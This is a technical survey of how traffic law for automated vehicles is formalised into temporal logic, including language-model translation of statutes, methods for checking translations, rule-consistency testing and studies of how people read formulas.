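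Salem and colleagues accept that developers need precise specifications, and they try to keep the assumptions behind them visible. They distinguish "norm behaviour", which is what is generally expected on legal, social and ethical grounds, from "target behaviour", which is what the car should do in a particular scenario. Developers first analyse the legal and other sources. They then describe the scenario and its concepts in an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them, and add rules for deriving the permitted manoeuvres. Software checks the result for consistency, and if it finds an error, the developers revisit the rules, the ontology or the sources.

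In one example, a car has a general duty to let a pedestrian cross at a marked crossing. To apply this duty, the developers have to assume that a person standing at the kerb intends to cross, and the method records this assumption together with the manoeuvre that depends on it. They may need a different assumption if the person is a few metres away from the markings. An adult would probably wait, but a child might believe that the car has to stop there too.

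Such a record helps when an assumption turns out to be wrong. Suppose a German court ruled that automated cars must keep the distance a human driver would need, so the reaction time in Maierhofer and colleagues' rules had to rise from 0.3 seconds to one second. At 108 km/h, a gap of 20 metres that had satisfied their distance rule would become too short. Their rule against unnecessary braking allows sharp braking when the gap is too short, so braking sharply at 20 metres would no longer break that rule. Engineers who had recorded where the 0.3 seconds was used would know to check both rules.

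## Translate rules with language models and check the result

Repeating the legal research for each country is slow. Writing the formulas by hand is also slow, but a language model can draft one in seconds. Virginia's driving code has 207 sections. Earlier researchers judged 114 of them relevant to automated vehicles and wrote formulas by hand for six. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) addresses the other 108, which average 273 words each. Virginia is only one state, and hand-written formulas also need constant upkeep because legislatures keep amending their traffic laws.

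A full translation pipeline finds the provisions that apply to a situation, fills in what their text leaves out, writes the formula and checks the result. Most published systems concentrate on one or two of these four steps.

### Find the provisions that apply

In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the first step on Chinese law. They divided four national traffic laws and a national standard into 310 provisions, and described driving situations with 227 tags, such as "T-intersection" and "crosswalk". For each provision and tag, they asked a language model whether the provision describes a situation that includes the tag, for a total of 70,370 yes-or-no questions. The researchers also answered these questions in their own annotations.

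Recall is the share of the correct tags that the model finds. Precision is the share of its chosen tags that are correct. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without help | 0.956 | 0.193 | 0.304 |
| Model fine-tuned on annotated provisions | 0.390 | 0.873 | 0.441 |
| Model that looks up passages in a standard | 0.925 | 0.397 | 0.513 |
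| Jian and colleagues' method | 0.953 | 0.763 | 0.804 |

Without help, the model found nearly all the correct tags but added about four wrong tags for each correct one. Jian and colleagues think it relied on which things usually occur together on real roads. For example, if a provision mentions traffic lights, the model often adds "intersection" or "crosswalk" even though the text mentions neither. Their method leaves the model unchanged and trains a short sequence of artificial "words" for each tag, which goes into the prompt with the question.

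The system retrieves a rule only if the situation has all of the rule's tags, so a wrong tag can keep it from retrieving a rule that applies. Suppose a rule about red lights wrongly carries the tag "intersection". At a pedestrian light in the middle of a block, the system would not retrieve the rule, and the car would get no instruction to stop. A missing tag can make a rule apply too broadly. Without the tag "work zone", a speed limit for work zones would apply everywhere.

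In the second half of the experiment, the model turned the retrieved provisions into lists of what a car must and must not do. Jian and colleagues reduced 5,897 recorded scenarios to 896 different combinations of tags and wrote the correct lists by hand. They measured how many words the model's lists shared with the handwritten ones. Their method scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, compared with 0.36 and 0.39 for the best baselines.

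These scores show that better retrieval helps, but they do not measure legal correctness. If the correct requirement is "do not overtake when the vehicle ahead signals left" and the model writes "right" instead of "left", eight of the nine words still match and the score is 0.89. "Stay behind a car that is indicating to turn left" expresses much the same duty, but it shares only one word with the original and scores 0.11. Jian and colleagues also report BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words in context. It gives paraphrases higher scores, but it can also miss the difference between "left" and "right" because they occur in such similar contexts.

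A developer needs to know how many requirements are wrong and whether any would make a car break the law, but can't learn either from an average similarity. In a separate field test with twenty vehicles, experts did check the violations that the system reported.

The language model, Qwen3-8B, is small, and a larger one would probably need less help. It did well on driving licence exam questions, which are worded much like the law, but poorly at applying the same law to a concrete situation. Jian and colleagues have since attached derived requirements to more than 1,500 km of mapped road in nine robotaxi areas in the United States and China. One wrong requirement can affect every road with the same tags.

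### From a sentence to a formula

*TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) was an early attempt to translate traffic rules into temporal logic with a language model. The researchers collected 50 rules with matching formulas, gave GPT-4 two as worked examples and tested it on the other 48. It translated 35 of these correctly (72.9 per cent) when the prompt had it reason step by step, and 21 (43.75 per cent) when it did not. With step-by-step reasoning, every formula was grammatical, and the most common errors were in connectives such as "and", "or" and "if … then".

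Manas and colleagues had already replaced vague wording in the rules, so GPT-4 did not have to interpret it. For example, they changed the German duty to drive only at a speed that allows constant control into a duty to drive below the maximum speed limit. A lawyer could object that a car on ice can be below the limit and still be too fast to control.

Some of their reference formulas would also benefit from a lawyer's review, because a model that reproduced a formula exactly would get full marks even if the formula misstated the law. One rule requires drivers at roundabouts and crossroads to give way to a pedestrian crossing the street or a cyclist on their left, "unless there is a traffic sign number 205 indicating otherwise". The formula covers only pedestrians at a pedestrian crossing, so it doesn't protect someone who crosses elsewhere. Sign 205 is Germany's give-way sign, so the formula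 also removes the duty to give way where that sign stands.

Zin and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to translate their twenty court-derived rules about the solid white line into Prolog, a logic programming language. In a four-stage prompt, they asked the model to fill in the missing context before writing any logic. The model identifies who may or must do what under which conditions, describes the road scene in plain language, maps the description to predicates, and writes the program with an explanation.

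They compared this with two simpler methods, in which the model received nineteen worked examples, apparently the other nineteen rules, and translated the remaining one directly. One of these methods used ordinary English. The other used a version that was closer to logic. All three methods came with a list of 60 predicates from earlier hand-written translations. Human experts, whom the paper does not name, judged the results:

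| Method | Correct translations out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Four stages | 15 |
| Directly from ordinary English | 12 |
| Directly from more regular English | 11 |

Twenty rules are too few to establish that the four stages help. The staged method and direct translation from ordinary English differed on only five rules, and the staged method was right on four of those. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance three times in eight. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger. The error rates are therefore out of date, but the errors themselves are still instructive.

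One of them concerns lanes "designated for traffic travelling straight ahead or turning left". When translating directly from ordinary English, the language model wrote "and" where the experts wanted "or". With "and", the rule would not cover a lane marked only for traffic going straight ahead. But if the court meant lanes with a combined arrow, which allow both movements, "and" would be reasonable. The English sentence allows both readings, so the court's decision is needed to settle which is right.

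Another rule forbids drivers to start overtaking if the lane is too narrow to pass without crossing the line. All three methods lost the connection between the narrow lane and the ban. That connection matters because a lane can be too narrow to pass a lorry but wide enough to pass a bicycle.

The other two rules that every method failed on contain no instruction. Under one, crossing the line does not in itself violate the separate ban on overtaking. Under the other, a pedestrian crossing the road may trust that no vehicle will come from the left in the oncoming lane. The prompt requires the model to classify each rule as an obligation, a prohibition or a permission, and these two rules don't fit any of those categories well.

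Zin and colleagues also found that the model tended to turn rules such as "Stop until the light turns green" into fixed prohibitions, because Prolog has no built-in operators for time. For vague terms, it often created a predicate such as "safe distance" without defining what counts as safe.

### Correct grammar, wrong meaning

Studies outside traffic law also find that language models get the grammar right far more often than the meaning. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that over 90 per cent of generated temporal logic formulas are grammatical, but that no study has reduced errors in meaning below 10 per cent for open-ended tasks. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), the older model GPT-4o translated only 49 of 112 aerospace requirements correctly. One of its formulas required a system to set an output at the very moment it entered a mode, which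 the requirement did not demand.

*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) shows that formulas often pass the usual automatic checks without having the intended meaning. In total, 86.2 per cent of the formulas that this translation system produced were grammatical, could be satisfied by some trace and were not trivial, but only 27.8 per cent had the intended meaning. So at least two thirds of the formulas that passed all three checks were wrong.

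Newer general-purpose models do better. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found them already accurate enough to be useful in practice with only a few examples in the prompt. Some errors were hard to spot. One formula looked like an ordinary "if this happens, then do that" rule but was not true in all the same situations as the requirement. The wording of another requirement matched the structure of the logic, so every model translated it correctly even though the researchers had rated it as hard.

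The length of a provision is a poor guide to which formulas need closer review. On the benchmark of 1,475 formulas in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), models did worse as the correct formula became more complex, but the length of the text had a less consistent effect. A reviewer who checked only the longest provisions could easily miss a short one with a difficult "unless" clause.

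### How a plausible error escapes

Virginia requires drivers to pull over for an approaching emergency vehicle that has its lights and siren on. They must move to the nearest edge of the road, clear of any intersection, as quickly as traffic permits, and stay there until the vehicle has passed, unless a law-enforcement officer directs otherwise. Saha and colleagues present their formula for this section as an example of what their system does well. With shorter names, it is:

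G( amb ∧ ¬off → F( stop ∧ ((stop U over) ∨ G stop) ) )

Here `amb` means that the emergency vehicle is approaching, `off` means that an officer is directing traffic, and `stop` means that the car is standing in the rightmost lane or on the shoulder, clear of the intersection. The predicate `over` is true once the emergency vehicle is no longer approaching or an officer is directing traffic.

If a translation drops "¬off" from the condition, it still looks like a reasonable formula for pulling over. The table compares the formulas with and without "¬off" on three drives.

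| Drive | Under the law | Published formula | Without "¬off" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car pulls over until the ambulance has passed | Lawful | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| An officer waves the car on, and the recording ends while it is still moving | Lawful | Satisfied | Violated |
| The car blocks the ambulance for two minutes, and five minutes later parks in the rightmost lane | Unlawful | Satisfied | Satisfied |

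The versions give different results only for the drive with the officer. If the test recordings contain no officers directing traffic, the tests will not reveal the missing exception. Such omissions are worth looking for because "unless" appears in 23 per cent of the sections and "except" in 30 per cent.

The last drive shows that the published formula is wrong too. It expresses "as quickly as traffic permits" with F, which only means "eventually". If the recording ends with the car parked in the rightmost lane, clear of any intersection, the drive satisfies the formula no matter how the driver treated the ambulance. A time limit would fix this, as it would for the German duty to return to the right-hand lane, though the logic Saha and colleagues use measures time only in steps.

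Changing one connective can disable a rule. In 2024, only the GPT models correctly interpreted "at roundabouts and crossroads" as "at a roundabout or at a crossroads". With "and", the condition is never true, because no place is both. A monitor using that rule would not flag a driver who forces a pedestrian to jump back at a crossroads. The formula would still pass all three checks in *NeuroNL2LTL*, because the logic doesn't rule out a place that is both.

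### Look for drives on which translations disagree

When there is no correct formula to compare with, software can compare several translations with one another. Saha and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, each at a less random and a more random setting, to produce four candidate formulas for each section. The first drafts of all four had the same meaning for only 25 per cent of the Virginia sections, compared with 87 per cent for a benchmark of robot instructions that average nine words.

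The software converts each formula into an automaton, a state diagram that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. If L(φ) is the set of traces that satisfy φ, the disagreement between two formulas is

(L(φ₁) \ L(φ₂)) ∪ (L(φ₂) \ L(φ₁))

which contains every trace that satisfies one but not the other. For the two ambulance formulas, this set includes the drive with the officer. The system picks a few such traces and asks a language model whether the law allows them. It then returns the answers to the models that wrote the formulas, and they try again. It is easier to judge one drive than to write a whole formula, and a lawyer could do it without learning logic.

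The formulas converged for 107 of the 108 sections, but one was true of every trace. For each of the other 106, two of the researchers looked at one of the shortest traces that violate the formula and judged whether it also violates the law. If they disagreed, a third researcher decided. In 89 cases, or 84 per cent, the trace did violate the law.

This test can show that a formula is too strict, but it reveals little about whether the formula is too lax. For example, the ambulance formula correctly rejects a recording in which the car never pulls over, but that doesn't show whether it would also reject one in which the driver blocks the ambulance and parks later. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that the test checks only a necessary condition, and they suggest adding more traces, including ones that the formula accepts.

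The models can agree and still be wrong. If all four candidates share a mistake, no trace distinguishes them, and the system accepts the result. Saha and colleagues chose this design because the models in their tests were much more likely to share a correct answer than a mistake. This may be less true of law, where different models have probably learned from many of the same driving manuals. Kimi K2.5 also served as the judge, so it partly assessed its own work.

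A shared vocabulary can hide mistakes as well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted a list of 352 predicates for the whole code. Virginia's section on aggressive driving describes several kinds of behaviour, such as speeding and following too closely, but the resulting formula was only

G( ¬ego_aggressive_driving )

The models can easily all produce this translation, because it leaves the whole legal question to whoever programs the predicate. The formulas also tended to omit distances, speeds and named roads when the list had no predicate for them.

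### Compare the formula with a second description

In *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024) checked a formula against a description of the same rule in another form. They wrote the formula by hand, but the check would work equally well on a formula generated by a language model. The rule, based on Chinese law, forbids consecutive lane changes in the same direction. They set the minimum interval between lane changes at ten seconds because the rule would otherwise be subjective.

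One version of the formula forbids a car from moving left twice within ten seconds, or right twice within ten seconds. Wan and colleagues also drew a state machine, a diagram of lane positions and the moves between them. There, going left, right and left again is lawful because the two left moves are not consecutive. A model checker, a program that tries every possible sequence of moves, found that the formula wrongly classifies this sequence as a violation.

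A more careful formula agreed with the state machine in all 16,666,625 states the program found when it simulated 25 seconds in one-second steps. The check could still miss violations that depend on intervals shorter than one second.

Wan and colleagues wrote both descriptions from one reading of the law, and they concede that they cannot guarantee the state machine is accurate. If a court decided that the rule should prevent weaving left, right and left within ten seconds, the model checker would have led them to reject the better formula.

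### Divide the checks between software and lawyers

Some checks need no legal knowledge and can run on every draft. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes formulas for dangerous test scenarios, such as a car cutting in. A program rejects drafts with unknown predicates, impossible accelerations or an attack condition that is already true before any attack. The model can try up to three times to repair a draft, and the system never runs one that still fails. These formulas do not express traffic law, but similar checks would suit formulas that do. For example, searching the map would show that no place satisfies "at a roundabout and at a crossroads".

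| Question | Who can answer it | Error that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formula grammatical, and does it use known predicates? | Software | "And" instead of "or" |
| Can the formula be both satisfied and violated? | Software | A dropped exception |
| Does its condition ever arise on the map? | Software | A condition that arises in the wrong places |
| On which drives do two translations disagree? | Software | A mistake that both translations share |
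| Which of the two is right about such a drive? | A lawyer | A drive that nobody thought to ask about |
| Are all the relevant provisions and court decisions included? | A lawyer, with search software | A decision that the search missed |
| Do the predicates and numbers match the legal terms? | A lawyer and an engineer | A limit that a court later changes |

A language model can also suggest answers to the legal questions, as it does in Saha and colleagues' system. This helps when there are many drafts to sort. But a model that misread the law when it wrote the formula may misread it again when it answers these questions, so someone with legal training should check at least a sample of its answers. The sample should include drives on which all the translations agree, such as the one in which the driver blocks the ambulance and parks five minutes later.

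## Test the written rules for contradictions, gaps and misreading

Even if a lawyer approves each formula in a set, the set may be impossible to obey, fail to cover a common situation, or contain a rule that no driver could ever break. Software can check for these faults without legal knowledge because they are properties of the formulas. After that, people have to read the rules, and experiments suggest that they do this less well than they think.

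### Four searches for software

| Test | What the software searches for | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A drive that obeys all the rules in a given situation | There is none, so the rules contradict each other |
| Vacuity | A drive that breaks the rule | There is none, so the rule constrains nothing |
| Coverage | A situation to which no rule applies | There is one, so the rules have a gap |
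| Conflict | A situation where one rule permits or requires what another forbids | There is one, so someone has to rank the rules |

The consistency test has to start from a situation because an empty road satisfies every junction rule. If S describes the situation, such as "four cars have stopped at the junction", and φ₁ to φₙ are the rules, the software asks whether any trace satisfies

S ∧ φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

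Bozga and Sifakis's published decision procedure does not cover temporal rules. However, a model checker can try every possible case for one fixed junction with a few cars and discrete time steps. If each of four cars is approaching, waiting, in the junction or gone, there are only 4⁴ = 256 combinations, before adding waiting times and turning directions.

Conflicts need a separate test because a consistency test can miss a clash between what one rule requires and what another permits. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification of Timed Automata* (Alves and Schwammberger, 2022) gives the example of a red light with a green arrow for turning right. One rule requires the driver to stop, and the other allows the turn if there is enough space. A car that stops and stays put obeys both rules, so they pass the consistency test. The software can detect the conflict only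 if it also records which actions each rule permits.

### Two Highway Code rules, ready for a conflict search

Alves and Schwammberger want to find such conflicts automatically in the UK Highway Code. They have prepared Rules 170 and 171, which cover entering a road junction. They draw each rule as a flowchart, then turn the flowchart into a timed automaton.

The automaton for Rule 170 has four states: away from the junction, at the junction, checking for a gap, and on the junction. The car may start checking for a gap only if there is no potential collision and no pedestrian ahead. Looking out for these hazards takes between t₁ and t₂, because a real car can't decide instantly. If there is no safe gap, the car returns to the "at the junction" state and starts again.

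The next step is to run the automata for several rules side by side in UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata, and search for states in which the rules conflict. Alves and Schwammberger leave this to future work, so their paper does not report whether any rules conflict. They plan to start from an existing UPPAAL model of a turning protocol, which does not yet follow the traffic rules precisely. If rules do conflict, they expect the car to need priorities that depend on the situation.

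Their automata also need more detail before a search can find some faults. Rule 171 requires drivers to stop behind the line at a stop sign. The automaton requires the car to observe the sign and the white line, spend some time there and find a safe gap, but it does not model stopping, which is left for a later version. A search of the current version therefore could not detect a car that rolls slowly over the line.

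### Four cars stop together

A consistency test can find a deadlock in the right-hand rule for an all-way stop. If four cars, one from each direction, stop at the same moment, each has another on its right and must wait at its entrance until that car enters the junction.

Let t_W be the moment when the western car enters, and name the other moments in the same way. "Until" lets the western car enter at the same moment as the southern one, but no earlier. The four formulas therefore require

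t_W ≥ t_S ≥ t_E ≥ t_N ≥ t_W

A number cannot be greater than itself, so all four moments must be equal. Waiting forever would violate the formulas, because "until" requires the awaited event to happen. Only drives in which all four cars enter at once satisfy them.

This is harmless if all four cars turn right, since their paths do not cross, but they crash if they all go straight on at the same speed. In the junction with 6-metre right turns described earlier, cars 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide would hit each other after about nine metres. Adding a rule that two cars whose paths cross must never be in the junction together leaves no drive that satisfies all the rules.

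The exact wording of the safety rule matters here. If it only forbids collisions, the software will find a drive that obeys every rule, in which all four cars creep half a metre over the line at the same instant, stop, and then cross one by one. The software would report that the rules are consistent, so somebody should look at the drive it found before accepting the answer.

A test with only three cars would miss this contradiction, because one car always has nobody on its right and goes first. Software that compares different rules in pairs would also miss it, because the circle comes from a single rule applied four times.

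Human drivers usually solve the problem by waving someone through. A formal rule needs an explicit exception, such as "the right-hand rule does not apply when cars at all four entrances stopped at the same time", and another rule for who goes first in that case.

### Is a waiting car already in the junction?

Bozga and Sifakis define a junction as a piece of the graph that includes its entrance vertices, and [c@j] is true of a car on any vertex of that piece. A car waiting at its entrance therefore already counts as being in the junction. The calculation above assumes that it does not, which is the natural reading of the formulas.

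This matters because of how "until" is defined. A formula φ₁ U φ₂ holds if φ₂ is true at some step k ≥ 0 and φ₁ is true at every step before k. If φ₂ is true at step 0, there are no earlier steps, so φ₁ need not hold at all. In the right-hand rule, φ₂ is "the car on the right is in the junction", which is true as soon as that car reaches its entrance. Taken literally, the rule therefore imposes no constraint, and a western car that takes the southern car's turn satisfies it, even though people would read the rule as forbidding this.

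The obvious fix is to count only cars that have moved past the entrance. The table shows how each definition affects three of the all-way-stop rules.

| Rule in words | If the entrance is part of the junction | If only the area beyond the entrance counts |
|---|---|---|
| A driver who finds no other vehicle can proceed | Every drive satisfies it | The driver must enter eventually |
| Let cars that are already there go first | Two cars may never wait at the same time | Cars waiting at other entrances do not count |
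| If two cars arrive together, the one on the right goes first | Every drive satisfies it | Works for two or three cars, but not for four |

The repair rescues the right-hand rule but damages the rule about cars that are already there. Suppose the southern car has been waiting for three seconds and the junction is otherwise empty when the western car arrives. Under the narrower definition, nobody is in the junction, so the western car may drive straight in ahead of the southern one. The paper does contain an instruction for simulated cars that lets the longest-waiting car move, but this instruction is separate from the traffic-rule formulas. One way to add the missing rule is

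G( at(c) ∧ at(c′) ∧ c′.wt > c.wt → at(c) U in(c′) )

Here at(c) means that c is waiting at its entrance, and in(c′) means that c′ has moved past its own entrance. If c′ has waited longer, c must stay until c′ has gone.

The English rule gives a car going straight priority over an oncoming car that is turning, but the formula only requires the car going straight to enter eventually. The turning car can therefore go first without violating the formula.

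A developer can find faults like these without reading definitions closely. They can replace "right of" with "left of" in the formula and run the monitor again on the same traces. If no verdict changes, either the rule is vacuous or the traces never contain the situation it covers. They can also write a short trace that ought to break the rule and check whether the monitor reports a violation.

Some vacuous rules are harmless. Alves and Schwammberger point out that an automated vehicle satisfies by design a ban on checking a smartphone while driving. A vacuity test would flag that rule, but a person could safely ignore the warning.

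### "At the same time"

Even with the definition repaired, the right-hand rule will rarely apply, because it requires the two waiting times to be exactly equal. If waiting times are real numbers, this practically never happens. A recording has a limited number of frames, so ties are possible but still rare. At 25 frames per second, two cars that each stop at a random moment within the same ten seconds will stop in the same frame one time in 250.

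Drivers cannot compare waiting times exactly, just as they cannot compare speeds accurately. *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) describes traffic rules as properties that humans can reliably apply, and says this is why the rules depend on the layout of the road rather than on an accurate comparison of speeds.

The natural fix is to add a tolerance. Suppose two cars count as arriving together if they stop within 0.5 seconds of each other, and otherwise the first to stop goes first. The western car stops at 0 seconds, the southern car at 0.4 and the eastern car at 0.8. The western car is turning left and the others are going straight.

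| Pair | Difference | Rule that applies | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| West and south | 0.4 s | Vehicle on the right | South |
| South and east | 0.4 s | Vehicle on the right | East |
| West and east | 0.8 s | First to stop | West |

So south goes before west, west before east, and east before south. Three cars are now enough for a contradiction, and they don't have to stop at the same moment.

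Two vehicles can each arrive within half a second of a third but more than half a second apart. Karimi and Duggirala's fixed time steps avoid this problem. With half-second steps, west and south share a step and east comes later, so the order is south, west, east. But two vehicles that arrive very close together can fall in different steps.

No definition avoids both problems, so the rule writer has to choose which one to accept. Suppose all arrivals less than some fixed interval apart count as simultaneous, and if A is simultaneous with B and B with C, then A is simultaneous with C. However short the interval, a chain of closely spaced moments then connects any two arrivals, so a car that stopped a minute ago arrived "at the same time" as one that stops now. Steps that begin when the first car stops are probably the better choice, because a borderline case then puts two cars in a debatable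 order but never blocks the junction.

### Situations that no rule covers

A coverage test for two opposite cars that stop at the same time is short enough to do by hand. Each car can go straight, turn left or turn right, which gives six combinations if it doesn't matter which car is which. Bozga and Sifakis have formulas for four of them, but not for both cars turning right or both turning left.

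Two right turns never meet, so that gap is harmless. Two left turns pass in front of each other. In the example junction, the centre lines of their paths come within about 2.6 metres. That leaves about 80 centimetres between two cars 1.8 metres wide, but only about 10 centimetres between two lorries 2.5 metres wide, before allowing for the way long vehicles cut corners. The rule writer has to decide whether two vehicles turning left may go together, and needs a map that includes widths to do so.

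Other gaps arise when equipment fails. Alves and Schwammberger mention a broken traffic light and a sign hidden by graffiti or dirt. Without a further rule for such cases, the car might stop forever. A search finds this gap only if the model allows the light to be broken. If the light can only be red or green, as in Bozga and Sifakis's model, the software will report that the rules cover every state of the light.

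Coverage tests also produce many false alarms, because traffic law leaves most behaviour unregulated. For example, no rule specifies which of two empty lanes a driver must use when entering a car park. A useful test therefore checks situations where two road users want the same piece of road, or where every available action breaks some rule.

### How well do people read formulas?

None of these searches can show whether a formula means what the law means. Somebody has to compare the two, and many researchers recommend temporal logic partly because people can supposedly read it. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) looked at 25 papers that made this claim and found that none had tested it on anyone other than the papers' own authors.

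Siu and colleagues then tested 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each person saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification in signal temporal logic, a temporal logic for measured quantities such as positions. They had to decide whether the specification guaranteed that the blue team would win, could not be satisfied by any plan, or could be satisfied by a plan in which blue loses.

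On average, participants answered 45 per cent of their 30 questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give about 33 per cent. Familiarity with formal methods helped only a little, and participants who had it were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

The kind of mistake participants made is more worrying than their average accuracy. They usually judged valid specifications correctly but were wrong about most of those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reviewer of traffic rules could make the same mistake by imagining one careful driver who obeys the formula and approving it without checking whether a reckless driver could obey it too.

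Practice during the task didn't help much. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) gave 55 people a similar game with only two answers, valid or invalid. Two groups had to draw three winning routes before calling a specification valid, or one losing route before calling it invalid. For one of these groups, software also checked whether each route satisfied the specification.

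| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No routes required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Routes without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Routes with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant. Out of ten questions, the best group averaged half a correct answer more than the worst and took twice as long. The overall average was 65 per cent, but this does not show that people did better than in Siu and colleagues' experiment, because guessing between two answers gives 50 per cent.

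In the group without feedback, 34 per cent of the routes did not satisfy the specification they were meant to illustrate. One participant imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, which is a promising way to test a traffic rule.

### Misreadings with a pattern

The capture-the-flag studies measure how often people make mistakes, and studies of single formulas show where they make them. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers to translate between short English sentences and linear temporal logic, the basic logic of "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) continued this work with more groups and over 3,000 answers, and also covered traces that end, as recordings of traffic do.

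| Group | Wrong when describing a formula | Wrong when writing one |
|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 logic students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |
| 24 respondents from a temporal logic symposium, 2023 | 20% | 34% |

The groups did not all answer the same questions, so small differences between rows mean little. But every group made more mistakes when writing than when reading, and even specialists got about three formulas in ten wrong, although the sentences were as simple as "Red is on exactly once". Four of the mistakes would be easy to make with traffic rules.

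| Mistake | What would happen with a traffic rule |
|---|---|
| Leaving out "always" | The monitor checks the right-hand rule only at the first moment of the recording |
| Thinking that the event after "until" may never happen | A reader believes that a driver satisfies the pedestrian rule even if the pedestrian never reaches the pavement |
| Thinking that the waiting must end as soon as that event happens | A reader believes that the western car must drive off the moment the southern car enters |
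| Using "eventually" and forgetting what came before | A rule meant to allow exactly one lane change accepts a drive with three |

In the first study, a missing "always" was the most common mistake in writing formulas. Nine of the eleven students in the last round misunderstood whether the event after "until" has to happen. Because these mistakes are regular, software can warn about them, for example by asking "Should this hold throughout the drive?" when a formula has no "always". They are also useful for teaching. brownplt's *LTL Tutor*, built by a group that includes Greenman, chooses exercises based on the misconceptions that learners' answers suggest.

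### From a grid to a road junction

The 35 and 55 per cent error rates can't be used to predict how often a traffic lawyer would misjudge formal rules. Siu and colleagues decline to apply their figures to real robots. Most of their participants were new to the logic, all were new to the game, and none had more than one session. Their formulas restrict positions during numbered time steps. A traffic rule with predicates such as "in the junction" gives the reader more context, and a lawyer who knows the Highway Code may notice at once that a formula gives priority to the wrong car.

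Traffic is also harder because real rules involve several moving vehicles, while the opponents on the grid never moved. Every question about the grid had an objectively correct answer, but experts may disagree about the law. Hurley and colleagues also left "until" out of their formulas, although it is one of the operators people most often misread.

Knowing the subject can even make a reader more likely to misread a formal rule. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Vinter and colleagues with Z, a language for specifying software. When a specification referred to real things, trained computer scientists tended to reason informally about them instead of following the logic. A reader who knows what "in the junction" normally means is unlikely to check whether the entrance counts.

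The bias towards approval probably carries over to the review of traffic rules. Vinter found it in Z, Siu and colleagues found it in signal temporal logic, and their reanalysis of Greenman and colleagues' data showed a similar pattern in linear temporal logic. Nobody in these studies was reviewing traffic law, but there is no obvious reason why traffic lawyers should differ.

### Structured English and diagrams

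Few lawyers read temporal logic, so several groups have tried to replace the formulas with something closer to ordinary language. *Structured Natural Language for expressing Rules of the Road* (Irvine, Bruto da Costa and colleagues, 2023) proposes sentences of the form "IF … you MUST …", with an optional "UNLESS" for exceptions. The vocabulary comes from standard lists of road features and driving behaviours, and the plan is for software to translate the sentences into logic. In one example, the instructions for a car approaching a crossroads are written on three lines: "Reduce throttle input OR", "Apply brakes" and "AND Slow down".

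A driver can read this sentence without training, but it has two meanings. The layout suggests that the car must slow down, whichever method it uses. Under the usual order of operations, "and" is applied before "or", so easing off the throttle would be enough, even if the car kept its speed on a downhill road. A developer would have to choose one meaning before translating the sentence.

The format does not remove vague terms either. "IF Overtaking you MUST make sure that: Road is Clear Ahead" follows the grammar but doesn't specify how far ahead the road has to be clear. Irvine and colleagues warn that their language allows unverifiable rules, and that a duty to "be aware that" something is the case can never be verified.

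They evaluated the language on selected rules from the Vienna Convention and the UK Highway Code. This is a fair test of whether the language can express real rules, but not of whether reviewers find more mistakes with it. The nearest evidence on that comes from Siu and colleagues, who presented their specifications as formulas, indented English text and decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy.

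Logical English, developed by the computer scientist Robert Kowalski and his co-workers, uses restricted English sentences that run directly as a logic program. This removes a source of error, because nobody has to translate the rules into logic separately. But a reader can still misjudge what several clear sentences imply together. Even with one clear rule, such as "Wait until the vehicle on your right has entered", a reader may not notice that four cars at an intersection could all end up waiting for one another.

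Diagrams have similar strengths and limits. The flowcharts that Alves and Schwammberger draw from the Highway Code are easy to compare with the text because each box corresponds to an instruction. But each flowchart covers only one rule, so a reader will not see a conflict between two rules. Traffic Sequence Charts, a diagram language for traffic scenarios, have a formal meaning, so software can look for contradictions between diagrams. *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts* (2024) describes a method for doing this.

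### Ask lawyers about scenes

Saha and colleagues' system asks a language model whether specific drives are legal. A lawyer could answer the same questions without reading any notation, and software could compare the answers with the monitor's verdicts. The table shows some scenes for the all-way stop under the repaired rules with exact ties.

| Scene | Verdict of the formal rules | Question for the lawyer |
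|---|---|---|
| The southern car stops 0.1 seconds after the western car and goes first | Violation | Does the law treat this as a tie? |
| A driver stops at an empty junction, changes her mind and reverses into a driveway | Violation | Did she have to go on? |
| Four cars stop together, and the northern driver goes first after the western driver waves | Violation | May a driver give up priority by waving? |
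| Two opposite cars stop together, and both turn left at once | No violation | May they go at the same time? |

Each answer leads to a specific change in the rules. If a tenth of a second counts as a tie, the right-hand rule needs a tolerance. If the driver who reversed did nothing wrong, the rule about empty junctions wrongly states a permission as a duty and needs correcting.

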